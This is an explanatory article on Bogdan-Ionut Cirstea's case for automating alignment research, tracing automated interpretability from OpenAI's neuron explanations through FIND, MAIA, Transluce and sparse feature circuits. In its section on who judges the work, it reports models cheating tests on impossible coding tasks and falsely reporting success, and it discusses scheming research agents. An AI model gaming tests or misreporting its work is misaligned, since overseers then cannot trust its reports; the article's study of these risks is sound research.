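# Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea on Automating Interpretability Research for AI Alignment

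## Cirstea's 2023 proposal to automate alignment research

Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea is an independent AI safety researcher who argues that AI systems should do much of the research needed to make AI safe. Since 2024, Cirstea has said that this has already begun in interpretability, the research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. In automated interpretability, AI models do interpretability work that people would otherwise do.

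Cirstea has a PhD and postdoctoral experience in machine learning. The Foresight Institute's profile *Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea* lists two research interests, the promise of automating alignment and the overlap between deep learning, neuroscience and alignment. Cirstea has written no long essay on interpretability, only brief comments and link posts on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. Link posts share someone else's paper with little or no commentary. Of the twenty posts Cirstea published there between June 2023 and May 2024, seventeen are link posts. Two of those concern neurons inside neural networks, and about half compare networks with human brains or human perception.

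Cirstea makes the general case most fully in *How promising is automating alignment research?* (2023), a project proposal of a few pages. Most of his work on it was funded by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced AI could lead to large-scale suffering.

### Alignment, scale and the inside of a network

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The standard method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the announcement that Cirstea takes as a model, acknowledges that people will not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves, and that OpenAI's current techniques "will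 not scale to superintelligence".

OpenAI and Cirstea use the word "scale" differently. For OpenAI, a technique scales if it keeps working once the system is more capable than its supervisors. Cirstea calls automated alignment plausibly the most scalable research agenda, meaning that the amount of research can grow with computing power instead of with the slow training of new scientists. An approach could scale well in Cirstea's sense but not in OpenAI's if it produced a great deal of research that nobody could check.

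Interpretability offers some help to raters who cannot judge a model's answer, because they may still be able to inspect how the model arrived at it. A language model contains many units called neurons, each with an activation, a number that varies with the input. Labelling a neuron from a single example can be misleading. Suppose a neuron's activation jumps at "bank" when the model reads "She paid the cheque into the bank". If it also jumps at "Thames" and at the opening words of a contract, "bank neuron" is the wrong label.

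A better unit of description may be the feature, a pattern of activity that stands for one concept and often spreads over many neurons. "Financial institution" might be a pattern across forty neurons, of which the researcher's neuron is only one. To find such patterns, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits another network's activations into features, few of them active at once. In the common version, the autoencoder takes a list of activations x, computes from it a much longer list f of feature strengths (none below zero), and rebuilds the original list from f as well as it can. Training minimises

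‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ is a constant that the researcher picks. The first term grows when the copy is bad. The second grows with every feature that is switched on, so the autoencoder ends up describing each word with a handful of features. Somebody still has to look at what switches on feature number 20,417 and write "financial institution" beside it.

Features also affect one another. In the example, the features for "paid" and "cheque" might strengthen "financial institution" and weaken "riverside", which makes the model more likely to continue with "teller" than with "fishing". A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as this one. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by intervening on it. Here, they could switch off the "cheque" feature and check whether "fishing" becomes more likely.

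### A research workforce made of models

Cirstea posted the proposal on 28 November 2023, days before applications closed for the 2024 AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work part-time on safety projects. Cirstea proposed a literature review, with at least four collaborators and no experiments, to gather evidence from deep learning, AI governance, neuroscience and prediction markets on whether automating alignment research would work. In the same document, Cirstea also argues that it would work, closely following OpenAI's plan.

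Under the proposal, developers first build and align a roughly human-level AI researcher. Cirstea expects it to resemble the language models of 2023, which seem relatively easy to align, though not robustly. The developers then run an enormous number of copies, which could produce "the equivalent of millions of person-years of alignment research" within a couple of months, more than unaided humans have ever done. People can then delegate the alignment of superintelligence entirely to these AI researchers.

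OpenAI had announced the same approach in July 2023, giving itself four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date. To align the first automated researcher, the company planned to develop a training method that provides a useful signal even on tasks people struggle to evaluate. It would then search the resulting model automatically for problems in its behaviour and internals, and test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them.

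The figure of millions of person-years is easy to reconstruct. Doing a million person-years of work in two months would take six million copies of a model working at human pace, or 600,000 working ten times faster. But more labour doesn't always bring faster progress, because some research has to wait for an experiment to finish. Copies of one model are also not independent researchers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, that agents with the same weights, training and data will tend to produce correlated work. If one makes a mistake, many of the others probably will too.

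One of Cirstea's several reasons for optimism is commercial. Companies want helpful models whether or not they worry about extinction, so many will pay to align systems like the current ones, which are also the systems that would produce the automated researchers. Plans that aim directly at superintelligence lack this commercial incentive because nobody knows what the product will look like. This is a good reason for optimism, but a limited one, because customers pay for help they can recognise, and the worrying part of alignment research is where people are bad at recognising good work.

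Cirstea also considers cost, comparing the price of running GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with the effort of bringing new human scientists into the field. He suggests that governments might fund automated research, citing the £100 million a year that Britain was giving its AI Safety Institute. He adds that the sooner automation becomes possible, the more the automated researchers will resemble existing models, and the more existing findings about those models will apply to them.

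### Two conditions and a forecast

Cirstea considers the plan especially promising if aligning roughly human-level systems is relatively easy, and if at least a few months pass between the arrival of fully automated alignment researchers and a significant probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final.

Automating alignment research depends heavily on how easy it is to align human-level systems. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an essay on OpenAI's plan, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which developers need alignment to safely build the automated researcher, but need the researcher to work out how to achieve alignment. They can get around this by starting with a modest solution, then alternately improving the system and its alignment. This works only if the automated researcher is easier to align than artificial general intelligence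 (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

The proposal links to a critique, *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, which argues that a human-level alignment researcher is already an AGI and also a human-level capabilities researcher. If so, the plan could reduce the time available for alignment, because the automated researchers that could spend a few months on it could spend those months making AI more powerful instead, and their owner would have to choose. Cirstea listed the relative timing of automated alignment research and automated capabilities research among the questions for the review.

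The months may also not be available. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts no "buffer" between the first expert AI scientist and the wide use of AI agents in high-stakes settings, because capabilities will advance unevenly and continuously, with many developers in many countries deploying systems along the way. This makes a quiet interval for research look unlikely, though it does not directly contradict Cirstea's condition, since wide use is not yet a catastrophe. On the other hand, continuous progress would let partly automated safety research start well before it is fully automated. The essay expects large productivity gains for both safety and capabilities researchers.

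Cirstea cites Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, to show what is at stake. According to the proposal, on 10 November 2023 Metaculus forecasters expected the probability of human extinction by 2100 to fall from 10% to 3% if OpenAI announced by 30 June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment. Cirstea writes that this prediction, "if taken at face value", would probably make automating alignment one of the most impactful projects for reducing the risk.

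But a conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome on learning that something has happened, whether or not that thing affects the outcome. Suppose alignment is either easy, with a 2% risk of extinction, or hard, with a 12% risk, whatever OpenAI does. Suppose also that alignment is easy in 90% of the worlds with an announcement and 20% of the worlds without one. The risk is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3% with an announcement and 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12% = 10% without one. These are exactly the Metaculus figures, even though OpenAI's plan has no effect on the risk in this model.

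The real plan might well have some effect, but the forecast doesn't show how much. It concerns an announcement, which could be mistaken or could rest on methods other than automation. In June 2026, the 218 forecasters on Metaculus' *OpenAI solves alignment before June 30 2027* gave the announcement a 1% chance. Even if the announcement would cause the whole drop of seven percentage points, a 1% chance of it would produce an expected drop of 0.07 percentage points.

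### Who judges the work

Suppose both of Cirstea's conditions hold, so the automated researchers are honest and there is half a year to spare. If they deliver a long report concluding that the next model is safe to deploy, somebody still has to decide whether to believe it.

This is the main objection to delegating alignment, and Bowkis and colleagues give the most developed version of it. They assume that the research agents are not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They worry that alignment research is full of what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a far more capable model in the world. Another is combining evidence from several tests. Ten independent tests that each miss a dangerous model 20%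 of the time will all miss it about once in ten million cases, but ten tests that share a faulty assumption may all miss it 20% of the time. A safety report that treats such tests as independent will be far too confident, even if every individual result in it is correct.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human scientists make these mistakes too, but argue that automation makes them harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Models also make mistakes that people do not expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could alert the model to the test. The paper's examples from early 2026 models are cruder. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis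 and colleagues expect that to change as tasks get harder to verify.

In other sciences, experiments eventually expose bad judgement. Charlie Griffin argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment is at a disadvantage here because direct feedback is often unsafe. Similarly, testing a new drug on a patient is more informative than testing it in a petri dish, but also more dangerous. Capabilities researchers can train a model, measure it and try again at tolerable risk, while alignment researchers cannot test a theory by releasing a superintelligence that might be misaligned.

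Grading research may not be much easier than producing it. *Training AI to do alignment research* gives one reason, though it later questions how widely this concern applies. In 2021, two prominent alignment thinkers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, debated how fast AI would take off, and informed readers came away unsure who was right. Graders could be just as unsure about AI-written arguments on alignment.

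Cirstea returned to the subject in a 2026 comment on the LessWrong post *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The post discusses the idea that a language model learns from its training text to imitate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects one of them, such as a helpful assistant. Because no superintelligence wrote any of that text, a model pushed to that level would have to extrapolate, and could arrive at values that humans would never endorse. Cirstea replied that developers can instead aim for aligned, human-level automated researchers, a kind of persona the training data should already contain, and "mostly defer" the rest of the problem to them.

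This is a strong reply to the post, because careful, well-meaning scientists have left a great deal of text behind and superintelligences have left none. It is weaker if a model's research skill comes mainly from heavy reinforcement learning, which the post argues builds new circuits that owe little to any human character. Cirstea's reply also does not address the problem of judgement. It concerns the researchers' values, which Bowkis and colleagues were willing to assume were good, but well-meaning researchers can still be wrong, and copies of one researcher can all make the same mistake. In the same thread, the post's author asks how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, would verify a fully general alignment solution if AI helped to produce it.

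The proposal therefore depends a good deal on which parts of alignment research people can check. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), considers empirical work easier to evaluate than conceptual work, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that automated research was already practical on problems with gradable outcomes. Much of interpretability is empirical. If a model labels feature 20,417 as standing for financial institutions, a researcher can feed in new sentences about banks and rivers and count how often the label holds.

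Cirstea's proposal does not single out interpretability. It comes closest when it suggests theoretical results on "ML transparency" as a topic for the smallest version of the review. Nicky Pochinkov's *AISC 2024 project summaries* (2023) lists automated interpretability under a different team, led by Alice Rigg, which wanted to explain more features and find better measures of an explanation's quality. OpenAI's plan, by contrast, included automated interpretability as a way to search the automated researcher for problematic internals, and OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons in a smaller model. Interpretability became prominent in Cirstea's argument only in the 2024 comments.

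## From automatic neuron explanations to interpretability agents, 2023 to mid-2024

Two months before OpenAI announced the plan that Cirstea took as a model, its researchers published a working example of automated interpretability. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Researchers had previously done this kind of work by hand, which is impractical for large networks. OpenAI presented the work as part of an attempt to automate alignment research itself, and expected explanations to improve as models did.

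### Explain, predict and score

The method starts by running 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recording a neuron's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). According to *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) notes for a university seminar, the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly then go to GPT-4, with the activations marked. GPT-4 writes a short explanation, such as "words about money". Given only this explanation and some text, another copy of GPT-4 predicts the activation at each token. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if they are unrelated.

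Here is an invented example with five tokens:

| Token | My | cheque | reached | the | bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "words about money" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Both rows have an average of 3. To get the correlation, subtract 3 from every number, multiply the two results for each token, and add up the products, which gives 57. Then divide by the square root of the two rows' sums of squares, 72 and 68, multiplied together:

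57 / √(72 × 68) ≈ 0.81

That is a high score, but a worse explanation could score higher. If GPT-4 had written "the word 'bank'" instead, and the predictions had been 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the score would have been 0.92, although this explanation leaves out the cheque. If the neuron also responds to "salary" and "invoice" in other texts, "words about money" is the better explanation despite its lower score. The reliability of a score therefore depends on the text used to compute it.

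Most of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI found explanations that scored at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 neurons, under 1% of the total, and considered most of these neurons not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 of the network was 0.147. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, though GPT-4's improved when it had to generate counterexamples and revise its explanations based on how the neurons responded to them.

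The effect of model size is more worrying for automating this work. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores improve slowly as the explainer grows but "plummet" as the explained model grows. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. Safety researchers most need to understand the largest models, so explainers would have to improve faster than networks become harder to explain, which they were not doing in 2023.

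Some of the difficulty may come from trying to explain individual neurons. Bills and colleagues also looked for weighted combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could describe, alternating between writing an explanation and adjusting the combination to fit it. In layer 10, these combinations had an average score of 0.718, higher than roughly 98.5% of single neurons. This is encouraging, but some of the improvement comes from the procedure itself, which adjusts each combination to raise its score. In late 2024, Transluce, an interpretability startup, still built its own neuron descriptions on the same three steps.

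### Predicting a neuron without explaining it

Even a perfect score for an explanation would not show what the neuron does for the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might make a capital letter more likely in the next word or help to count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would predict its activations equally well in both cases.

Bills and colleagues had a way to test for this, called ablation scoring. They replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while the network is running, then measure how far its output probabilities move. They compare this with the movement when they replace the activations with the neuron's average:

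ablation score = 1 − (movement with predicted activations) / (movement with average activation)

The score is 1 if the predicted activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average activation. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were more critical in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they collected sentences containing words that fitted the explanation and others containing words that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron activated on only 64% of the words its explanation covered (precision), and the explanation covered only 50% of the words that activated the neuron (recall).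 One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

How could such explanations score above 0.8? The score came from ten excerpts, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about "2001", but the score will reflect this only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If it appears in a fraction p of all excerpts, the chance of that is

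1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

For a token that appears in one in a thousand excerpts, this is about 0.5%. The explanation will nearly always get a perfect score, though half of what it predicts is false.

Among the 300 neurons, the original score barely correlated with performance on the new test (−0.1), so researchers cannot use it to tell which of the best explanations are accurate. The score may still be useful more broadly, because the sample included only neurons that had scored at least 0.8.

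Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the effects their explanations implied. Suppose some neurons are labelled as representing years. The researchers give the network the text "The year after 2023 is", but set those neurons to the activations they had for "The year after 2000 is". If the label is right about what the neurons do, the network should continue with "2001". They ran such tests on unit conversion, number comparison, verb tenses and capital cities. On most of them, choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as choosing neurons at random, though neurons labelled as numerical did somewhat better.

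Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing one neuron was enough. A network may spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, so perhaps no explanation of a single neuron could pass this test. However, neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept had much larger effects than those chosen using GPT-4's explanations, so this limit does not fully account for the explanations' poor results. The result is for GPT-2 XL, and Huang and colleagues caution against extending it directly to other architectures.

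They also question whether plain English is precise enough to explain neurons. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Such an explanation is hard to check without first deciding which foods count as related. They suggest that a programming language might work better.

### FIND and the first interpretability agents

Nobody knows the correct descriptions of a real network's neurons, so in *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 artificial functions whose correct descriptions they knew. Some do arithmetic and some rearrange letters. Others imitate neurons by using a language model to return a number near 1 for words associated with a hidden concept and near 0 for other words.

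OpenAI's explainer received a fixed set of examples. Schwettmann and colleagues instead used an interpretability agent, a tool-using language model that forms hypotheses and runs experiments to test them. In FIND, the agent cannot look inside a function, but it can try any input and see the output.

In one run, GPT-4 began with six everyday words. The function returned 0.98 for "car" and close to zero for the rest, including "cat" and "house". The next batch included "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001), so GPT-4 guessed that the concept involved transport. It tried "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13), "boat" (0.0004) and several more vehicles, then concluded that the function responds to "ground transportation vehicles". The correct answer was road transport. GPT-4's answer was close but too broad, because it included trains even though the function had returned a low value for "train".

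The GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often because it got the general behaviour right but missed a detail. Some FIND functions contain a deliberate exception, such as returning a country's capital unless the country is in South America, and agents could overlook these exceptions. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since a dangerous model might well behave normally except in rare circumstances.

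Letting the agent experiment did not always help, and the benefit depended a good deal on the inputs it started with. On functions that imitate concept neurons, GPT-4 succeeded 56% of the time when it had to choose all its own inputs, and 89% of the time when it was given ten examples and could not experiment. Two of the ten were words that people had picked as related to the concept, a considerable hint. Without it, an agent that starts with "apple" and "dog" may never find a function that responds only to spiders. Experimenting after seeing the examples added nothing on these functions, but it raised success from 74% to 92% on factual ones, such as matching gemstones to colours.

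Weaker models had a more basic problem. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, often made up a function's output without running it.

### MAIA and the bow tie

In April 2024, much of the same group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) moved from artificial functions to the neurons of real image-recognition networks. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which is built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. MAIA writes short Python programs that call tools to retrieve the 15 photographs that activate a neuron most, generate new pictures from a text prompt, edit existing pictures, and record the neuron's response to any of them. It revises its hypotheses after each experiment and continues until it has an answer.

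MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, the laboratory's own account, describes one such investigation. A user asks MAIA what a certain neuron detects. MAIA retrieves the photographs that activate it most, which show people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. It considers three hypotheses: facial expressions, chins and neckties. The photographs don't show which is correct, because a picture of someone wearing a tie usually includes their chin. So MAIA generates a picture of a face and edits it to add a bow tie, and the neuron responds more strongly. Since the face is otherwise meant to be the same, this is evidence that the neuron responds to neckwear. OpenAI's explainer couldn't run that comparison because it saw only a fixed set of examples.

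To evaluate MAIA's descriptions, Rott Shaham and colleagues took 100 neurons from each of three networks. Human experts described a quarter of them, using the same tools as MAIA. The researchers then generated new images that should or should not activate each neuron if a given description were right, and recorded the neuron's responses. MAIA's descriptions predicted these responses better than descriptions from MILAN, an earlier system that labels a neuron in a single step, and often about as well as the experts' descriptions.

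Another test used 85 artificial neurons with known concepts. Some responded to a single concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Judges saw the correct label beside two descriptions and chose the closer one. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to the human experts' 53% of the time and to MILAN's 73% of the time.

The 53% figure suggests parity, although judges preferred the experts to MILAN 83% of the time, a clearer win than MAIA's over MILAN. The experts described only about twenty of these neurons, so the difference may be due to which neurons the judges happened to see. The concepts were also simple, because the software behind the artificial neurons had to recognise them in a picture. These results suggest that MAIA could match experts at labelling simple visual concepts when both used MAIA's tools, but they provide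 little evidence about harder interpretability work.

MAIA's descriptions also had some practical use, which Huang and colleagues had not found for OpenAI's. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a network to recognise four breeds of dog in pictures where each breed usually appeared against its own kind of background. The network partly learned the backgrounds, and scored 73% when the researchers changed them. Without seeing any pictures that mixed breeds and backgrounds evenly, MAIA examined 50 neurons and picked out 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A simple classifier using only those 22 scored 84%, compared with about 71% for a random 22 and 76% for 22 chosen by a standard statistical method.

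Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA sometimes confirmed its first hypothesis when it should have rejected it, or drew conclusions from very few images. As a partial remedy, they had a new instance of GPT-4V describe the images without knowing the hypothesis. The image tools also failed. They might leave a bow tie in place when told to remove it, so the researchers told MAIA to ask for a replacement, such as a plain shirt. A better image generator improved the results, so some of MAIA's limits were those of its tools. The researchers still conclude that MAIA needs human supervision, and warn that its failure to find a problem is not evidence that there isn't one.

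Researchers have kept using MAIA's design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts its interface for newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts.

### A very early start

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already proposed using AI to do interpretability research. His post *Success without dignity* argues that humanity has some chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research fields devoted to the problem hardly grow. He calls interpretability "a particularly promising area" for automated research, because AIs might run many analyses quickly and work out how a larger, more sophisticated system thinks.

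A commenter whose identity is unconfirmed quotes this passage under the post and adds that it is arguably "already starting to happen" with agents like those in FIND and MAIA, though "very early, with obviously-non-x-risky systems" (systems that plainly pose no existential risk). Cirstea has taken the same general position since 2024 and cited MAIA in a signed comment on 26 October that year.

FIND and MAIA support the part about large numbers of analyses. There are hundreds of thousands of neurons to describe, and describing one is a small, repetitive job that an agent can do without a person at every step. The two papers offer much less support for the part about larger and more sophisticated systems. Karnofsky hoped that AIs would explain systems more sophisticated than themselves, but in all these experiments the explainer was the more capable model. GPT-4V is far more capable than the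 image networks that MAIA studied, and GPT-4 is far more capable than GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's scores also got worse as the explained model grew.

Labelling a neuron is also not enough to reach a conclusion about a system's thinking. After reviewing OpenAI's method and MAIA, Atkinson and Feucht argue that the hard parts of interpretability are mainly conceptual, because researchers do not know which units to interpret or what form an interpretation should take. If they are right, labelling many more neurons would not help much. Agents might eventually help with the conceptual questions too, but neither FIND nor MAIA tested them on any.

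The same comment quotes test results that the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, published in May 2024. Two models completed 20–40% of the short tasks, which would take a person less than an hour, such as fixing a problem on a Linux machine. They completed none of the long tasks, which could take four to 20 hours. A third model completed fewer than 10% of the short tasks and did not attempt the long ones. On long tasks, models began with good plans but did not test their solutions enough or correct early mistakes, much as MAIA settled on conclusions too soon. Neuron labelling suited the agents of 2024 partly because each job was short, whereas a whole research project would have been far beyond them. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

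## Cheap neuron descriptions, circuits and their proposed safety uses, late 2024

On 23 October 2024, Transluce released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had published that summer. OpenAI's 2023 descriptions covered a 2019 model, and most scored poorly. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted better descriptions at a price that would be affordable for larger models too. Over the next few weeks, Cirstea cited their result in LessWrong comments to argue that automated interpretability was becoming useful for safety.

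### Twenty-five guesses per neuron

Choi and colleagues ran the model on a large collection of chatbot conversations and web pages, and kept the excerpts that produced each neuron's strongest activations. A neuron in this model can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, and the two directions can mean different things. For example, one neuron activates positively on "east coast" and negatively on "Pacific North West". Each neuron therefore gets two descriptions, one for each direction.

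To describe a neuron, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, reads 10 to 20 excerpts with the most active tokens highlighted and suggests a description. It does this many times, with slightly different prompts. Another model, the simulator, uses each suggestion to predict the neuron's activations on fresh excerpts, and the suggestion with the highest explanation score is kept. The suggestions vary a great deal. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while one listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

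More guesses gave better descriptions, but with quickly diminishing returns, so Choi and colleagues also trained the explainer model. They generated 50 guesses for each of 2,000 neurons and trained GPT-4o-mini to produce the best ones directly. The untrained model would have needed about 150 guesses to match the trained model's results with 50. The trained model wrote the published descriptions, using 25 guesses for each direction of each neuron.

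Choi and colleagues then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself as an explainer, using some of these descriptions, and it scored slightly higher again. Unlike OpenAI's explainer and MAIA, which were far more capable than the networks they explained, this explainer was the same size as the model it explained, although it had learned from GPT-4o-mini's output.

### Human level, for three minutes

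For comparison, one of the researchers, the best of four experts who had tried the task, described 100 randomly chosen neurons by hand. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could check a draft's score and revise it. On new excerpts, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, so it might have been biased towards them. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that had no such training. The gap narrowed, with scores of 0.38 and 0.34, and the automated descriptions scored higher for 65 neurons.

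Cirstea described this as "3-minute-human-level automated interpretability", which is a fair summary. The result does not show how the explainer would compare with an expert who had an afternoon and could run experiments. The explainer also had 25 attempts at a high score, compared with about three for the expert.

The score can still fail to penalise descriptions that are too broad, a weakness Huang and colleagues found in OpenAI's version. People who tried Transluce's tools found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Some neurons also affected the model's behaviour at moderate activations, which the descriptions might not cover.

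### The bill for a whole model

Cirstea put the price at about 5 cents a neuron. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each:

32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons

458,752 × $0.05 ≈ $22,900

Choi and colleagues actually paid a little less. GPT-4o-mini cost $15,951 and the simulator cost $5,174, for a total of $21,125, or 4.6 cents a neuron. The total covers the labelling but not the researchers' time or the cost of developing the method.

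At 3.6 minutes per description, the human expert would need about 55,000 hours to describe both directions of every neuron, or roughly 28 years of full-time work. At $30 an hour, that would cost $1.65 million. The cost of automated descriptions should grow roughly in line with the number of neurons, so describing a model with ten million neurons would cost about $460,000, which a company that trains such a model could easily afford.

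The money buys a list of the things each neuron responds to. Choi and colleagues write that their method covers "the what, not the how". Explaining how the model reaches a decision, or how one neuron's activity produces another's, requires circuits.

### How to find a sparse feature circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a way to find circuits made of features instead of neurons. Their main example is grammatical agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. After "The teacher", the model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". The researchers measure this preference with a single number:

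m = log P("are") − log P("is")

Marks and colleagues first use sparse autoencoders to split the model's internal activity into features. The autoencoders miss 1–15% of the variance in that activity. The researchers keep this remainder in the calculation as an "error" term, so that the features and errors together reproduce the activity exactly.

Next, they ask how much each feature matters. They could run the model on "The teacher", replace one feature's activation with its value from "The teachers", and see how far m moves. Doing this separately for every feature would take far too long, so they estimate the result from the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes as the activation changes:

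estimated effect = gradient × (activation for "teachers" − activation for "teacher")

Suppose a "singular noun" feature has an activation of 5 for "teacher" and 0 for "teachers", and m falls by 0.3 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect is −0.3 × (0 − 5) = 1.5, so the replacement would multiply the odds of "are" over "is" by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model produce such an estimate for every feature at once. This linear estimate can be wrong where the model's response isn't linear, especially in early layers, so Marks and colleagues add up gradients at ten points between the two activations, which is slower but more accurate.

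They keep the features and errors whose effects exceed a threshold, then do the same for the connections between them. What remains is the circuit. To test it, they fix everything outside the circuit at its average activation and calculate

faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m for nothing) / (m for the whole model − m for nothing)

where "nothing" means that every part is fixed at its average. A circuit that fully reproduces the model's preference scores 1.

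Fewer than 100 features and errors accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because a single error can contain a lot of unexplained activity, and removing the errors from the model's main pathway badly damaged the circuit. The advantage may also not be general, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports small circuits made of neurons.

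The circuits can still be informative. The verb that follows "The athlete that the managers like" must agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. Marks and colleagues found features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others that detect the boundary of the phrase between the subject and the verb and help move this information to the end of that phrase.

They also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. A person inspected the 67 features in its circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and the researchers switched those off. Accuracy rose from 62% to 88.5% on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Further training on the original biased data raised it to 93%, the same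 as a classifier trained on balanced data. This is much better evidence of usefulness than a high explanation score, because the researchers correctly predicted what would happen when they changed the network.

A person still had to judge the features, but Marks and colleagues automated more of the process in another experiment. They grouped pieces of text by similarities in the model's internal activity, then found a circuit for each group. This produced thousands of circuits without anyone choosing a behaviour to study. Most had no labels, and the researchers call evaluating them an important open problem.

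### Shared circuits and hard problems

On 13 November 2024, Cirstea suggested that different models may share approximate circuits, and that researchers could automate finding them in a similar way. If so, an explanation of one model would help researchers explain the next. *Sparse Feature Circuits* provides a method for finding circuits but no evidence that models share them, because all its circuits come from one model, Pythia-70M.

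Cirstea had already shared a more discouraging result in October. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined how the work needed to answer questions about a network grows with its size. The link post added a single line to the abstract: "Seems like bad news for enumerative interp agendas." Enumerative agendas try to catalogue everything inside a network. Transluce's database is one such catalogue, but the bad news mostly concerns circuits:

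| Question about a network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond to these inputs and not to those? | Easy (polynomial time) |
| Which circuit gives the same output on this input, with at least one neuron that it cannot lose? | Easy (polynomial time) |
| Which circuit of at most u neurons gives the same output on this input? | NP-complete |
| Which set of at most u neurons, if removed, changes the output on this input? | NP-complete |
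| Which circuit of at most u neurons gives the same output on every possible input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, thought to be harder still |

For an NP-complete problem, checking a proposed answer is quick, but no algorithm can find answers quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Trying every possibility is impractical because a network of only 300 neurons contains about 10³¹ different sets of 20. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that the problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or if a circuit close to the smallest size is acceptable.

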